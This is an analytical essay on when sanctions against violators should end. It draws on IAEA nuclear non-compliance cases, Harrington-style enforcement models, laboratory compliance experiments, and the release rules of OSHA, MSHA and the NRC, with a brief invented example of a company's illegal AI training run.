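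Checking the record took much longer. Libya gave inspectors more access than its agreements required. The inspectors also met people from the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani scientist whose associates had supplied the programme. Libya alone could not fully answer some questions. The IAEA's final report, in September 2008, described several Libyan statements as "not inconsistent" with the agency's findings. The agency uses this phrase when it has too little information to confirm a claim but no credible information against it.

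The director general then declared that the issues were "no longer outstanding at this stage", and the Board agreed. Findlay explains that this was not a clean bill of health, which the IAEA never gives any state. The agency was still working towards a conclusion about undeclared activities when it moved Libya to routine inspections. The United States had already stopped applying one of its main sanctions laws to Libya in April 2004, a month after the Board's finding.

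In August 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, South Korea's government reported that scientists at a state institute had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000. Inspectors later learned of plutonium experiments from the early 1980s. They also learned of an earlier enrichment experiment after the IAEA asked about published information. The government maintained that it had not known about any of the experiments.

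The Board called the failures a "serious concern" that November, but noted the small quantities and saw no sign that the experiments had continued. It made no finding against South Korea, but the inspectors continued their work, and three years later the country obtained the broader conclusion. South Korea was thus checked more fully than Romania, which did have a finding against it.

In its initial declaration in May 1992, North Korea admitted to separating a small quantity of plutonium in 1990 at a nearly completed plant, according to Blix's 1993 IAEA briefing to the Security Council. Samples of the plutonium did not fit this account and pointed to at least one earlier round of separation. Inspectors wanted to examine two suspected waste sites, because the waste could show how much plutonium North Korea had actually made. American satellite images, which the Board saw in February 1993,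 showed a trench running from the plant to an underground tank.

North Korea refused access and announced that it was leaving the NPT. The Board made its finding on 1 April 1993, by 28 votes to 2. At this point the repair would have been fairly simple. North Korea would have had to let the inspectors into the two sites and explain the plutonium. A year later, it unloaded its reactor's fuel, which was another record of how the reactor had been used. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (1994) reported Blix's warning that the agency might soon be unable to tell whether North Korea had diverted plutonium, because inspectors had not been able to sample the fuel properly.

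In October 1994, the United States and North Korea agreed to freeze the plutonium facilities in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal postponed the full check of North Korea's declaration until much of the reactor project was finished, but the project never got that far. Mutalov (2025) judges in *UN Security Council’s Waning Role in Addressing Nuclear Nonproliferation* that the freeze worked for plutonium but did not catch a secret uranium enrichment programme that began in the late 1990s. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea had left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

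In the cases that closed, a change of government and thorough inspection seem to have partly substituted for each other. Inspectors checked little in Romania, where the old government had gone, but checked for years in Libya, where it was still in power. This may be a coincidence, since Libya also had far more to check.

### Whether owning up explains the lenient outcomes

Romania, Libya and South Korea all reported their own violations and were treated leniently, while North Korea did not report itself and was treated more harshly. South Korea had done laboratory experiments, but Libya had tried to build a bomb, and the Security Council's members were in effect asked only to take note. If the seriousness of the breach had decided the outcome, Libya should have fared about as badly as North Korea.

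Governments also had a reason to reward disclosure. Findlay notes that they knew in 2004 that Libya would set a precedent. If a state that came forward was reported for information only, that might encourage others, such as Iran, to cooperate.

Egypt does not fit this explanation well. IAEA staff noticed Egyptian scientific publications describing undeclared work. Inspectors then established that Egypt had failed to declare, among other things, 67 kilograms of an imported uranium compound, some fuel rods, and experiments that had continued until 2003. The director general reported this to the Board in February 2005 as "a matter of concern". As with South Korea, the Board made no finding, even though Egypt had not come forward itself and cooperated only after the IAEA asked.

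South Korea was also not fully candid. Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department at the time, thinks that both countries were plainly in non-compliance and that some of South Korea's earlier actions could be read as attempts at concealment. In 1999 it would not acknowledge the plutonium experiments, and in 2002 and 2003 it refused the agency's requests to visit its laser centre. By 2004 it was about to give inspectors wider access under the Additional Protocol, so confessing may have been less embarrassing than being found out.

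Cooperation after discovery fits all five cases better than disclosure does. It also bears directly on the legal question before the Board, which is whether the agency can verify that a state diverted nothing. A state that opens its laboratories helps answer that question, while one that blocks inspectors gives the Board grounds for a finding. On this view, disclosure matters mostly because it is an early and convincing form of cooperation.

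But politics could explain much of the same pattern. South Korea was an American ally taking part in the talks over North Korea's weapons, and it lobbied in Washington against a referral. Goldschmidt thinks these considerations dominated the Board's decision, and that its members later wanted to avoid putting Egypt in the same category as Iran. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of a state's cooperation from that of its friendly relations, particularly when friendly states find it easier to cooperate.

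Neither explanation accounts for why Romania, with the smallest breach, received a formal finding when South Korea and Egypt did not. Part of the answer may be that the finding did not harm the new Romanian government. The Board attributed the non-compliance to "the former regime", and Mohamed ElBaradei, who later led the IAEA, believed that the new government had wanted the inspection to discredit Ceauşescu further. Another part may be that, from 2003, IAEA staff no longer felt bound to use the word "non-compliance" in their reports and left that judgement to the Board.

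### Whether a search for anything else can end

A state can show inspectors the laboratories it has declared, but it cannot prove that there are no others in the country. Critics of a completeness test therefore object that it requires proof of a negative, which lets a hostile government keep a case open indefinitely by raising new questions. The IAEA itself accepts that absolute proof of compliance is impossible and that it has to rely on reasonable inferences.

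Iraq's nuclear case supports this objection. By October 1997, after six years of inspections, the IAEA had assembled what it called a "technically coherent picture" of Iraq's past programme and found no significant discrepancy between that picture and Iraq's latest declaration. Blix regarded some of the remaining questions as too petty to mention. A senior American official travelled to Vienna several times to contest the issues the inspectors wanted to close, because a favourable report would have strengthened the case for lifting sanctions. Jacques Baute, who later led the IAEA's Iraq team, said afterwards that the inspectors still had questions, but that concentrating on the past was no longer a sensible use of resources.

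Nobody formally closed the case after that judgement. The Security Council ended the IAEA's special mandate in Iraq in 2007 without declaring that Iraq was back in compliance. In March 2010, the IAEA's director general sent a letter praising Iraq's cooperation, more than twelve years after inspectors had largely finished investigating its past nuclear activities.

One objection to requiring a state to correct only the named fault is that this rewards the states that hide the most. If inspectors found one of a state's two secret laboratories, the state could declare that one, regain its ordinary status and keep the other secret. It would then be better off than a state that had hidden only one laboratory and had to declare it.

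A government that freezes or discloses one weapons program may still be hiding another. North Korea began working on uranium enrichment while its plutonium plants were frozen. Libya was considered a model of disclosure in 2004, but it had hidden some chemical weapons from the OPCW, and its new authorities declared them after Gaddafi fell in 2011. The nuclear inspectors' conclusions did not cover those weapons.

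The reply is the stronger argument, provided that the test does not require certainty. The Libyan case shows that such a test is possible. Inspectors worked through a list of specific issues, accepted a finding of "not inconsistent" where old events had left too little evidence, and finished within five years while keeping routine inspections in place. The Iraqi case mainly lacked someone with the authority to accept such a finding over a powerful member's objection.

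Egypt shows the risk of dropping a case without reporting whether it was resolved. In February 2005, the director general told the Board that checks on Egypt's declarations were ongoing, but he never sent it another report on the case. Findlay infers that the agency was satisfied, while Goldschmidt says the impression that the issue had been resolved was false. In 2007 and 2008, inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at Inshas, a nuclear site they had visited in 2004.

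How much doubt to tolerate should depend partly on who caused it. Some of the Egyptian work was up to 40 years old when inspectors asked about it, and a state can innocently lose records in that time. North Korea unloaded its reactor while inspectors were asking to sample the fuel. Releasing North Korea because the evidence was gone would have rewarded it for removing that evidence. Iraq, which could not prove that it had secretly destroyed its weapons, falls somewhere between the two.

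## How the prospect of release affects compliance

A state has a reason to comply if it can regain its ordinary status by passing inspections. Permanent measures remove that reason, because nothing the state does can end them. Since the 1980s, economists have studied the effect of possible release on compliance, mostly among polluters and taxpayers.

American firms seemed to obey pollution rules most of the time, although regulators rarely fined the firms they caught. In Connecticut, for example, officials recorded about 800 violations in an average year and imposed penalties in 21 cases, averaging $221 each (Heyes, *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, 2000). The economist Winston Harrington proposed in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) that a firm may comply to win back lighter treatment, even when the fine alone is too small to worry about.

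The prospect of release matters mainly because regulators cannot always deter violations by raising the fine. Legislators often cap fines, and a firm cannot pay more than it owns. Some corporations also put their riskiest work into subsidiaries with few assets. Even where the law allows larger fines, regulators may not impose them. Atkinson estimates in *Profiting from Pollution* that breaking the US Clean Air Act was profitable in 36% of cases even after the fine, although the regulator could have imposed a larger fine in every one of them.

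### Harrington's two groups

In Harrington's model, a regulator sorts firms into a light group, with rare inspections and small fines, and a strict group, with frequent inspections and larger fines. A firm caught violating in the light group moves to the strict group. When a firm in the strict group passes an inspection, it returns to the light group with probability *u*, which the regulator chooses. If *u* is 1, the firm returns after the first inspection it passes, much as it would if sanctions lapsed on correction. A low *u* works like a long probation, and if *u* is 0, the firm stays in the strict group permanently.

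In this model, the firm pays for compliance in every period, as it would pay to run a filter. The model therefore fits a continuing duty, such as accurate reporting, better than a one-off repair, such as deleting an illegal AI model.

Cason and Gangadharan (2006) assign numbers to the model in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. The light group has a 20% chance of inspection per period and a fine of 50, while the strict group has a 50% chance and a fine of 300. Suppose complying costs 200 per period. The firm discounts the future by a factor of 0.9, so a cost of 100 in the next period counts as 90 today.

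In the light group, the expected fine for violating is only 10 (20% of 50), so the firm violates. In the strict group, the expected fine is 150 (50% of 300), which is still less than the cost of complying, so a firm that looked only at the current period would violate there too. If it always violated, it would never pass an inspection or leave the strict group, and its total discounted cost would be 150 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,500.

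The alternative is to comply in the strict group until released, and then violate in the light group until caught again. Let *S* be the total expected cost of this plan for a firm now in the strict group, and *L* the cost for a firm now in the light group. Each equals the cost in the current period plus 0.9 times the expected cost from the next period on:

*L* = 10 + 0.9 × (0.8*L* + 0.2*S*)

*S* = 200 + 0.9 × [0.5*u* × *L* + (1 − 0.5*u*) × *S*]

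The first equation gives *L* = (10 + 0.18*S*) / 0.28. If *u* is 0.9, the second becomes *S* = 200 + 0.405*L* + 0.495*S*, and solving the two gives *S* ≈ 877 and *L* ≈ 599. Complying until released then costs far less than always violating, which costs 1,500. The table repeats the calculation for other values of *u*. Its last column gives the long-run share of periods in which a firm choosing the cheaper plan would violate.

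| Chance of release after a passed inspection (*u*) | Cost of complying until released | Cost of always violating | Cheaper plan | Long-run share of periods in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 877 | 1,500 | Comply until released | 69% |
| 25% | 1,455 | 1,500 | Comply until released | 38% |
| 10% | 1,737 | 1,500 | Always violate | 100% |
| 0% (permanent) | 2,000 | 1,500 | Always violate | 100% |

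With these numbers, a firm under a permanent sanction gains nothing by passing inspections, so it pays the fines and carries on. It does the same if release is very slow. Complying and paying the fines cost the same when *u* is about 22%.

However, the table also shows that releasing firms too quickly reduces compliance. A firm with a 90% chance of release complies for about two periods, returns to the light group and violates for about five. With a 25% chance, it must comply for about eight periods before release. A regulator that wants as much compliance as possible should therefore make release slow, but not so slow that the firm gives up on it.

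The argument against permanence also holds only if the expected fine in the strict group is less than the cost of complying. Suppose complying costs 100 instead of 200, while the expected fine in the strict group is still 150. The firm would then comply in the strict group even with no hope of release. It would violate in the light group until an inspector caught it once, and comply from then on. Releasing it would only give it the chance to violate again.

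In *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, Friesen (2001) looked for the way to sort firms that achieves a given level of compliance with the fewest inspections. In the best two-group scheme, a firm leaves the strict group as soon as it passes an inspection. If firms can never leave the strict group, the scheme needs as many inspections as not sorting firms at all.

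This is consistent with the table because Friesen's regulator moves firms into the strict group at random, as often as it likes, so a quick release does not reduce the total time they spend there. With a maximum fine of 300 and a compliance cost of 200, making a firm comply half the time takes an average of 0.33 inspections per period without sorting, and about 0.19 under Friesen's scheme. The scheme needs fewer inspections because it puts firms under heavier inspection when nobody has found anything wrong with them, which would be hard to defend if the strict group also involved caps or suspensions.

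Friesen also shows that sorting firms has no advantage if the regulator wants full compliance. A firm complies all the time only if complying is worthwhile even in the light group, and then it has no reason to fear the strict one. This matters for dangerous activities, because it may be tolerable for a factory to exceed its pollution limit 38% of the time, but it is not tolerable for a laboratory to secretly work on weapons that often.

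### What students did when release was easy or hard

Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 undergraduates at Purdue University. Each student used a computer to choose whether to comply or violate in each of 61 periods. The researchers used the inspection chances and fines above, and varied the cost of complying and the chance of release. After each period, the same conditions had a 90% chance of continuing for another, which stood in for the discount factor.

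The table gives the share of choices that were violations. The last column combines the two groups, using the researchers' counts.

| Cost of complying | Chance of release | Violations in the strict group | Violations in the light group | Violations in both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 18% | 83% | 59% |
| 100 | 10% | 22% | 73% | 47% |
| 200 | 90% | 37% | 89% | 70% |
| 200 | 10% | 49% | 86% | 58% |
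| 375 | 90% | 64% | 93% | 81% |
| 375 | 10% | 81% | 90% | 83% |

Students in the strict group violated less when release was easier, at all three costs. The difference was statistically significant each time, although the model predicts a difference only at a cost of 200. At that cost, it predicts that nobody in the strict group would violate when release was easy and everybody would when it was hard. The actual shares were 37% and 49%.

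Cason and Gangadharan explain the gap by assuming that people make mistakes, but fewer when mistakes cost more. In their version of the model, the probability of choosing a plan is proportional to exp(*U*/*μ*), where *U* is the plan's expected payoff and *μ* measures how noisy the choices are. If *μ* is close to zero, people nearly always choose the best plan, and if it is very large, they choose at random. With the paper's estimate of *μ*, 976, the formula predicts strict-group violation rates of 29% and 42% at a cost of 200. Both are somewhat too low, but the difference between them is about right.

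This is a problem for a regulator that wants to make release as slow as possible. With a 25% chance of release, complying cost only 45 less than always violating, and people who make mistakes would often get such a close choice wrong. Cason and Gangadharan calculate that a firm almost indifferent between complying and violating would comply only about half the time. The regulator would therefore have to offer a clearly better deal than the minimum needed to make complying worthwhile.

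At costs of 100 and 200, students violated more overall when release was easy (last column of the table), because they spent more time in the light group, where most of them violated. The prospect of release encouraged them to comply while they were waiting for it, but release did not make them comply afterwards. At a cost of 375, the two effects nearly cancelled out.

Much of this comes from the design of the experiment. The expected fine in the light group was only 10, so honest students lost money there. If compliance had been profitable under ordinary standards, returning to them would have done little harm. A regulator considering whether to release a violator should therefore ask how well its ordinary inspections work, as well as how the violator behaved under the special ones.

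Clark, Friesen and Muller (2004) got similar results from a similar experiment in *The Good, the Bad and the Regulator*. They labelled the choices "Option A" and "Option B" so that the words "comply" and "violate" would not influence participants. Cason and Gangadharan report that participants in that experiment complied 12% of the time in the light group and 75% in the strict group. The rates were 11% and 63% in the most comparable condition at Purdue, which had a cost of 200 and easy release. Clark and colleagues also compared Harrington's scheme with Friesen's and with plain random inspection. Harrington's did well on compliance per inspection, while Friesen's needed slightly fewer inspections.

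In an earlier tax experiment that bears on fixed terms, Alm, Cronshaw and McKee (1993) compared two responses to cheating caught in an audit. In one, the auditor also checked the person's next two returns, so participants could cheat until caught, report honestly for two rounds, and then cheat again. In the other, the auditor checked earlier returns, which the cheater could no longer change, and people complied more. The second response resembles wider clearance, and it works only where past conduct can still be checked, as it can with old tax returns. An inspector usually cannot measure what came out of a chimney two years ago.

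The students in the Purdue experiment earned a median of $12.75, so the results are weak evidence of how strongly a large company would respond to the same odds. They are better evidence of the direction of the effect, because each student faced both easy and hard release and the comparison does not depend on who took part.

### What permanence does before the first violation

A defender of permanent measures could object that the experiment starts too late, after firms have already broken the rules. On this view, a permanent ban mainly serves to deter firms that have not yet broken them, and what happens to the few that do matters less.

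This effect can only be small in Harrington's model, because being in the strict group costs a compliant firm nothing extra. But under the special measures in the invented case, the cap on training runs costs the company money however well it behaves. Suppose that each period in the strict group costs a firm a fixed amount on top of any fines, that compliance costs 200, and that the other numbers are unchanged.

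A firm in the light group saves 190 per period by violating, which is the cost of complying minus the expected fine of 10, but it runs a 20% chance of being moved to the strict group from the next period. To deter the violation, the move has to cost the firm at least 190 / (0.9 × 0.2), or about 1,056. If the strict group is permanent, a burden of about 156 per period is enough because the firm carries it forever. If passing an inspection brings a 90% chance of release, a compliant firm carries the burden for only about two periods, so the burden has to be about 533 per period.

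A permanent sanction therefore deters first violations with a much lighter burden. But if a firm violates anyway, perhaps because compliance costs more than the regulator thought, it is back in the situation of the first table, where it carries the burden whatever it does and saves money by violating.

Joseph Greenberg found a way to get most of the deterrent effect without this problem in *Avoiding tax avoidance* (1984). His scheme has three groups of taxpayers:

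- A small group whose members face a fair chance of an audit. Anyone caught cheating moves to the last-chance group.
- A large last-chance group, whose members seldom face an audit. An honest return at an audit sends them back to the small group. Cheating sends them to the permanent group.
- A permanent group, whose members face an audit every time and can never leave.

People in the last-chance group report honestly because they fear being moved to the permanent group, which is therefore empty. They stay in the last-chance group for a long time because they can return to the small group only after an audit, and audits are rare. As a result, most taxpayers are in the last-chance group at any given time. Greenberg showed that a tax office with a fixed budget could reduce evasion to any level it chose, as long as taxpayers cared enough about the future.

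The effect is easy to see with Harrington's two groups and a 10% chance of release. Without a permanent group, the firm in the strict group always violates, because complying costs 1,737 and violating costs 1,500. Now suppose that a firm caught violating in the strict group moves to a third group, with an inspection in every period, a fine of 300 and no exit. It would comply there, at a total cost of 2,000. The cost of violating in the strict group, *V*, now includes the risk of that move:

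*V* = 150 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 2,000 + 0.5*V*)

This gives *V* ≈ 1,909, so complying until released is the cheaper plan again. In the long run, the firm violates in 20% of periods instead of all of them.

The threat still depends on firms being able to leave the strict group. If the regulator makes that group permanent too, complying there costs 2,000, and the firm does slightly better by violating and risking a move to the third group. Greenberg's model is a good argument for permanent measures after a second violation, but it does not support them after the first.

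### When inspectors make mistakes

Everything so far assumes that inspectors are always right. Cason and Gangadharan point out that if inspectors sometimes find violations where there are none, every firm in Greenberg's scheme eventually ends up in the permanent group. The regulator then has to inspect every firm in every period, which the scheme was meant to avoid.

When measures are permanent, wrongful findings add up quickly. Suppose that each inspection has a 2% chance of wrongly finding a violation and that one finding leads to permanent measures. A fully compliant actor then has about a 49% chance (0.98³⁵) of passing 35 inspections in a row. With monthly inspections, it is more likely than not to be wrongly classed as a permanent violator in just under three years. These mistakes would fall mainly on the actors who let inspectors in most often.

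Requiring two findings helps compliant firms a great deal, as long as release is reasonably quick. In the three-group version of Harrington's model, if a passed inspection in the strict group brings a 90% chance of release, it takes an average of 2,305 inspections for mistakes to put a firm that always complies in the permanent group. With a 10% chance, it takes 345, because the firm stays longer in the strict group, where another mistake would be final. Slower release makes guilty firms comply for longer, but it also increases this risk for innocent ones.

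The usual answer to mistaken findings is to correct them on appeal and keep permanent measures for those who really broke the rules. An appeal works well if somebody can check the original finding. A second laboratory can test the same sample, and if its errors are independent of the first laboratory's, the chance of a mistaken finding falls from 2% to 0.04%. An appeal works less well when the finding rests on missing evidence, because an innocent party may have nothing to show. Heyes notes that schemes that let violators return to lighter treatment are usually robust to occasional mistakes, since a firm can recover from a wrong finding by passing later inspections.

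Letting sanctions lapse once a failure is corrected does not always protect firms that were wrongly sanctioned. Such a firm can still pass a new inspection, but if it was wrongly accused of holding a stockpile, it has nothing to surrender. If release requires correcting that specific failure, the sanction may be permanent. Allowing release after a period of verified good conduct would at least give the firm a requirement it can meet.

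### Endless and finite punishments

Game theorists have compared permanent and temporary punishments among parties without a regulator. In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed a cartel whose members agree to restrict their sales but can see only the market price, not each other's sales. A low price may mean that a member has sold too much, or just that demand was weak. The members respond to a low price with a price war of fixed length, then cooperate again. Weak demand sets off these wars even though nobody cheats, and the members still have to fight them, because otherwise everyone would start cheating.

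A treaty with imperfect monitoring raises the same problem. Suppose two countries agree to limit a dangerous activity. Each gains 10 per period while the agreement holds and nothing while it is suspended. A country that cheats gains a one-time extra 20. The monitoring system raises an alarm in 50% of periods in which someone cheats and in 2% of periods in which nobody does. Both countries use a discount factor of 0.9.

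If every alarm ends the agreement forever, neither country cheats, and the agreement is worth about 85 to each of them at the start, compared with 100 if there were no false alarms. Suspending the agreement for seven periods after each alarm also prevents cheating, and raises that value to about 91. The long-run difference is larger, because the countries cooperate about 88% of the time with seven-period suspensions, whereas under the permanent penalty a false alarm ends cooperation after an average of 50 periods.

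The suspension has to be longer if cheating is more tempting. If cheating brings an extra 30, a suspension must last 15 periods to deter it. If cheating brings more than about 37, even an endless suspension will not deter it. Endless punishment is therefore the best choice only when the gain falls in a narrow range just below that limit. A state that expects a decisive military advantage from cheating may well expect a gain above the limit, and the countries would then need better monitoring or a different kind of response.

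Endless punishment can be inefficient even when everyone sees who cheated. In 1986, Dilip Abreu studied cartels whose members can observe each other's output. He showed that a short, very harsh price war followed by a return to cooperation can deter cheating at least as well as a permanent return to ordinary competition. Members accept such heavy losses only because the war will end, and because refusing to take part would make it start again.

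In these models the punishment hurts everyone, including those who impose it, so its length matters a great deal. This is roughly true of a suspended treaty or a trade ban, but less true of resident inspectors in one company's data centres, who cost the regulator some salaries and take little from anyone else. The case against endless punishment is therefore stronger for bans than for inspections.

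### Companies and governments as violators

Unlike students in a computerized laboratory experiment, a company can hide its violations. Heyes describes several ways, such as building clean areas for inspectors to look at or buying enough surrounding land to keep their instruments at a distance. In one of his models, more frequent inspections make firms spend more on concealment, possibly enough to increase pollution, while more thorough inspections make them spend less. Concealment of this kind pays off over time, so a firm that expects frequent inspections forever has more reason to invest in it than one that expects them for two years. Making inspections more thorough would be better than permanently increasing their number.

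A company can also decide whether to report its own violations. Heyes summarises a model by Livernois and McKenna in which firms sometimes find that their pollution controls have failed. If the penalty for the failure is too harsh, they don't report it and leave the controls unrepaired. Permanent sanctions after any finding of a violation would probably have this effect on many firms, unless the regulator treated those that reported themselves more leniently.

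In Harrington's model, the regulator must also know firms' compliance costs to set the right chance of release. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) showed that Harrington's results may not hold when firms differ and the regulator does not know their costs. In the example above, a 10% chance of release would lead a firm with a compliance cost of 100 to comply most of the time, but a firm with a cost of 200 would stop complying. A regulator that cannot tell the two firms apart cannot set the right chance for both.

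The regulator may not be able to keep up the pressure on the second firm either. As Shimshack and Ward (2019) point out, maintaining a threat against frequent violators takes more resources because the regulator has to carry it out so often. Enforcement against a strict group full of firms with no hope of release would use up legal staff and court time that the regulator needs elsewhere.

The experiments resemble the situation of governments even less. Both relied mainly on fines, and usually nobody can fine a state. A government may also want a weapon for reasons that can't be measured in money, or expect to lose power before any release could come. But as in the models, a state has less reason to accept the burdens of compliance if its situation will be the same either way. The students knew the exact chance of release, and the computer always applied it. Iraq in the 1990s had a written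 promise of relief that American officials said they would not keep, so its effective *u* may have been close to zero despite the resolution.

A regulator can avoid part of the trade-off between release and protection by lifting some measures and keeping others. Heyes and Rickman (1999) modelled a related bargain, in which the regulator overlooks a firm's violations in one area in return for compliance in another. Suppose compliance costs 15 in each of two areas and the largest possible fine is 10 in each. The firm would normally pay 20 in fines rather than spend 30 to comply in both areas. Under the bargain, it would spend 15 to comply in one area and avoid the fines, so the regulator would get compliance in one area instead of neither.

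In the case of the company with the illegal training run, the regulator could lift the cap after a passed inspection, keep the frequent inspections and larger fines, and reimpose the cap after any new violation. In the numerical example, a compliant firm that returns to light inspection when the burden ends will violate again unless the burden is at least 533 per period. If inspections stay at the strict group's level, a burden of about 62 is enough to keep the firm compliant before and after release. The inspectors cost money, and the firm would rather be rid of them. But it still has a reason to comply, and the regulator does not have to rely on an inspection system that the firm has already evaded once.

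## What a past violation says about future conduct

The main argument for probation is that a company which has evaded inspectors once may be more likely than other companies to do it again. A violation is evidence about the company as well as the fault, and the company can repair the fault without changing whatever led it to break the rule.

In the invented case, the company's deletion of its illegal model is weak evidence of honesty, because an honest company that had made a mistake would delete the model once caught, and so would a dishonest one that wanted the cap lifted. The false report is much stronger evidence in the other direction, because an honest company would rarely file one. The regulator therefore has about as much reason to distrust the company in month 6 as it had in month 0. To learn more, it has to observe the company in situations where a dishonest company would probably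 act differently from an honest one.

If a high risk of future violations justifies special measures, it would also justify them for a company that has never broken a rule but resembles those that do, perhaps because its managers are rushed and its records are poor. Few people would accept a cap on such a company, though many would accept some extra inspections. Likewise, the risk that a violator will reoffend is a better reason to keep inspecting it than to keep a ban in place.

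### How many clean inspections are enough

Suppose that reliable firms pass 95% of inspections and unreliable firms pass 70%. After a violation, the regulator thinks the firm is equally likely to be either, so the odds that it is reliable are 1 to 1. Each passed inspection multiplies these odds by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. After *n* clean inspections in a row:

odds that the firm is reliable = (0.95 / 0.70)ⁿ

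Five clean inspections bring the odds that the firm is reliable to 4.6 to 1, and nine bring them to 15.6 to 1. To be 95% sure (odds of 19 to 1), the regulator needs ten. A failed inspection divides the odds by six, because unreliable firms fail 30% of the time and reliable ones 5%. The firm then needs six more clean inspections to make up the loss.

The length of a probation in years is a poor measure of its strictness, because ten inspections take ten months if inspectors come monthly and ten years if they come annually. The number of clean inspections needed also depends on the starting odds. If the violation was a deliberate lie, the regulator might start at odds of 1 to 4 and would then need fifteen clean inspections.

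Only 60% of reliable firms would pass ten inspections in a row, and the rest would have to wait longer through bad luck. If each failure restarts the count, a reliable firm needs about 13 inspections on average before the sanction lapses, and an unreliable one needs about 115. With monthly inspections, that is roughly a year for the reliable firm and nine and a half years for the unreliable one. The rule separates the two kinds of firm fairly well, but it eventually releases unreliable firms even though they have become no more reliable.

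All this assumes that the inspections are independent. If inspectors look at the same filter ten times, the ten results may provide little more evidence than one. A thorough inspection can provide as much evidence as several quick ones. Suppose reliable firms pass a very demanding inspection 80% of the time and unreliable firms pass it 10% of the time. Each pass then multiplies the odds that a firm is reliable by eight, so two passes are enough.

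### Whether good conduct lasts

A harder objection is that a firm may behave well only because of the special measures. Students in the Purdue experiment, for example, complied far more often under strict inspection than under light inspection. If unreliable firms pass 90% of inspections during probation but would pass only 70% afterwards, each clean inspection multiplies the odds that a firm is reliable by 1.06. The regulator would need 55 clean inspections to be 95% sure. If unreliable firms pass as often as reliable ones during probation, no number of clean inspections would distinguish them.

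The objection considerably weakens the case for probation, but regulators can arrive unannounced, which makes it harder for a firm to behave well only for inspections. They can also look for changes that would be expensive to undo, such as new monitoring equipment, because these still affect the firm's conduct after the inspectors leave.

Another response is to reduce the special measures in steps. A regulator could spend the last year of a probation inspecting the firm about as often as it inspects other firms, while keeping the power to reimpose the stricter measures quickly. It would then see something close to the firm's ordinary conduct. The firm would also have more opportunity to do harm during that year, which may be acceptable for a roofing company but not for a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses.

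Probation protects people while it lasts, even if conduct during it does not predict later conduct. But a fixed term of the same length would protect them equally well, so this benefit does not justify a test of good conduct.

### How three American safety agencies release violators

Three federal agencies in the United States use quite different tests before they return a violator to ordinary standards.

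| Agency and measure | What ends the measure | Ending rule |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA (workplaces): severe-violator programme | Three years after verified repair, plus conditions; two years under an enhanced settlement | Probation |
| MSHA (mines): pattern-of-violations notice | A clean inspection of the whole mine, or 90 days from the notice without a withdrawal order | Wider clearance, or a short probation |
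| NRC (reactors): less serious findings | A satisfactory extra inspection that covers the cause | Lapse on correction, including the cause |
| NRC (reactors): the worst performers still operating | A broad inspection and completion of agreed improvements, with up to two more years of extra oversight | Wider clearance, followed by closer supervision |

OSHA began its Severe Violator Enforcement Program in June 2010 without a procedure for leaving it. *Removal Criteria for the Severe Violator Enforcement Program* (Galassi, 2012) introduced one, by which time OSHA had brought 288 inspections into the programme. Employers could leave three years after the final disposition of their citations, for example through a settlement. In 2022, OSHA moved the start of the three years to the date the employer finishes the repairs, so the period no longer runs while the hazard remains.

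In addition to a waiting period, OSHA requires the employer to have paid its penalties, completed any settlement terms, received no further serious citations for related hazards and undergone at least one follow-up or referral inspection. An employer can shorten the waiting period from three years to two by agreeing to set up a safety management system, which an independent expert or a national union's safety representative must verify. OSHA thus accepts evidence that the employer has dealt with the cause in place of a year of observation.

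With the pass rates above, one clean inspection would move even odds only to about 1.4 to 1. OSHA's probation is therefore long but may include little testing. At the follow-up visit, the inspector also looks for similar or related hazards, and complaints or accidents can bring further visits. Still, a workplace can go three years without a recorded violation either because it is safe or because nobody checked it.

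OSHA is updating its severe violator programme and has taken down the public list of violators in the meantime. Some states run their own versions, and Virginia's counterpart to OSHA issued a revised directive on 1 July 2026.

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) can issue a pattern-of-violations notice to a mine with repeated "significant and substantial" violations, meaning those that could contribute seriously to a hazard. If inspectors find even one more such violation within 90 days, MSHA orders nearly everyone out of the affected part of the mine until the operator fixes the violation. After that, each new violation of this kind brings another withdrawal order.

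Under MSHA's *Termination of notice*, a rule still in force in January 2026, the notice ends if no withdrawal order follows within the first 90 days. Otherwise, it ends only when an inspection of the entire mine finds no significant and substantial violations. Operators may request the inspection, but MSHA does not tell them in advance when it will happen. Partial inspections also count if together they cover the whole mine within 90 days.

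A law firm, Ogletree, called the notice "potentially permanent" because of this test. The concern is reasonable for large mines. If inspectors check 100 places and each has a 1% chance of containing a significant and substantial violation, the mine passes 37% of the time. A mine with ten such places, run with the same care, passes 90% of the time. A limit on the rate of violations would treat the two mines more equally, although a miner at the large one might object that each violation could still kill someone.

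MSHA had never successfully used this power in 32 years, according to a 2010 report cited by the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears disputes over the agency's orders. MSHA blamed its own cumbersome procedures. In the 2013 rule, MSHA dropped the preliminary warning stage and stopped waiting for citations to become final before counting them. It kept the test for release, which follows the wording of the mine safety statute.

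The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has moved towards letting findings lapse once the plant corrects the problem. It grades inspection findings as green, white, yellow or red, from very low to high safety significance. Until May 2023, a finding above green counted against a plant for at least four quarters, even if the operator fixed the problem within one quarter. According to NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), a finding now closes as soon as the plant satisfies all the objectives of an extra inspection.

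That inspection covers both the broken part and the operator's required analysis of the cause. If a performance indicator returns to green before the inspection, the NRC opens a parallel finding to keep the matter open until inspectors have finished.

For a red finding or several yellow ones, the NRC uses a much slower process. Inspectors examine how far the plant's problems extend, and a third party assesses its safety culture. The plant remains under this process until it has carried out the commitments in a formal letter, even if the NRC has closed every original finding. The NRC warns in its manual that real improvement typically takes longer than several quarters. For up to two years afterwards, the agency may add meetings and as many as 200 hours of direct inspection.

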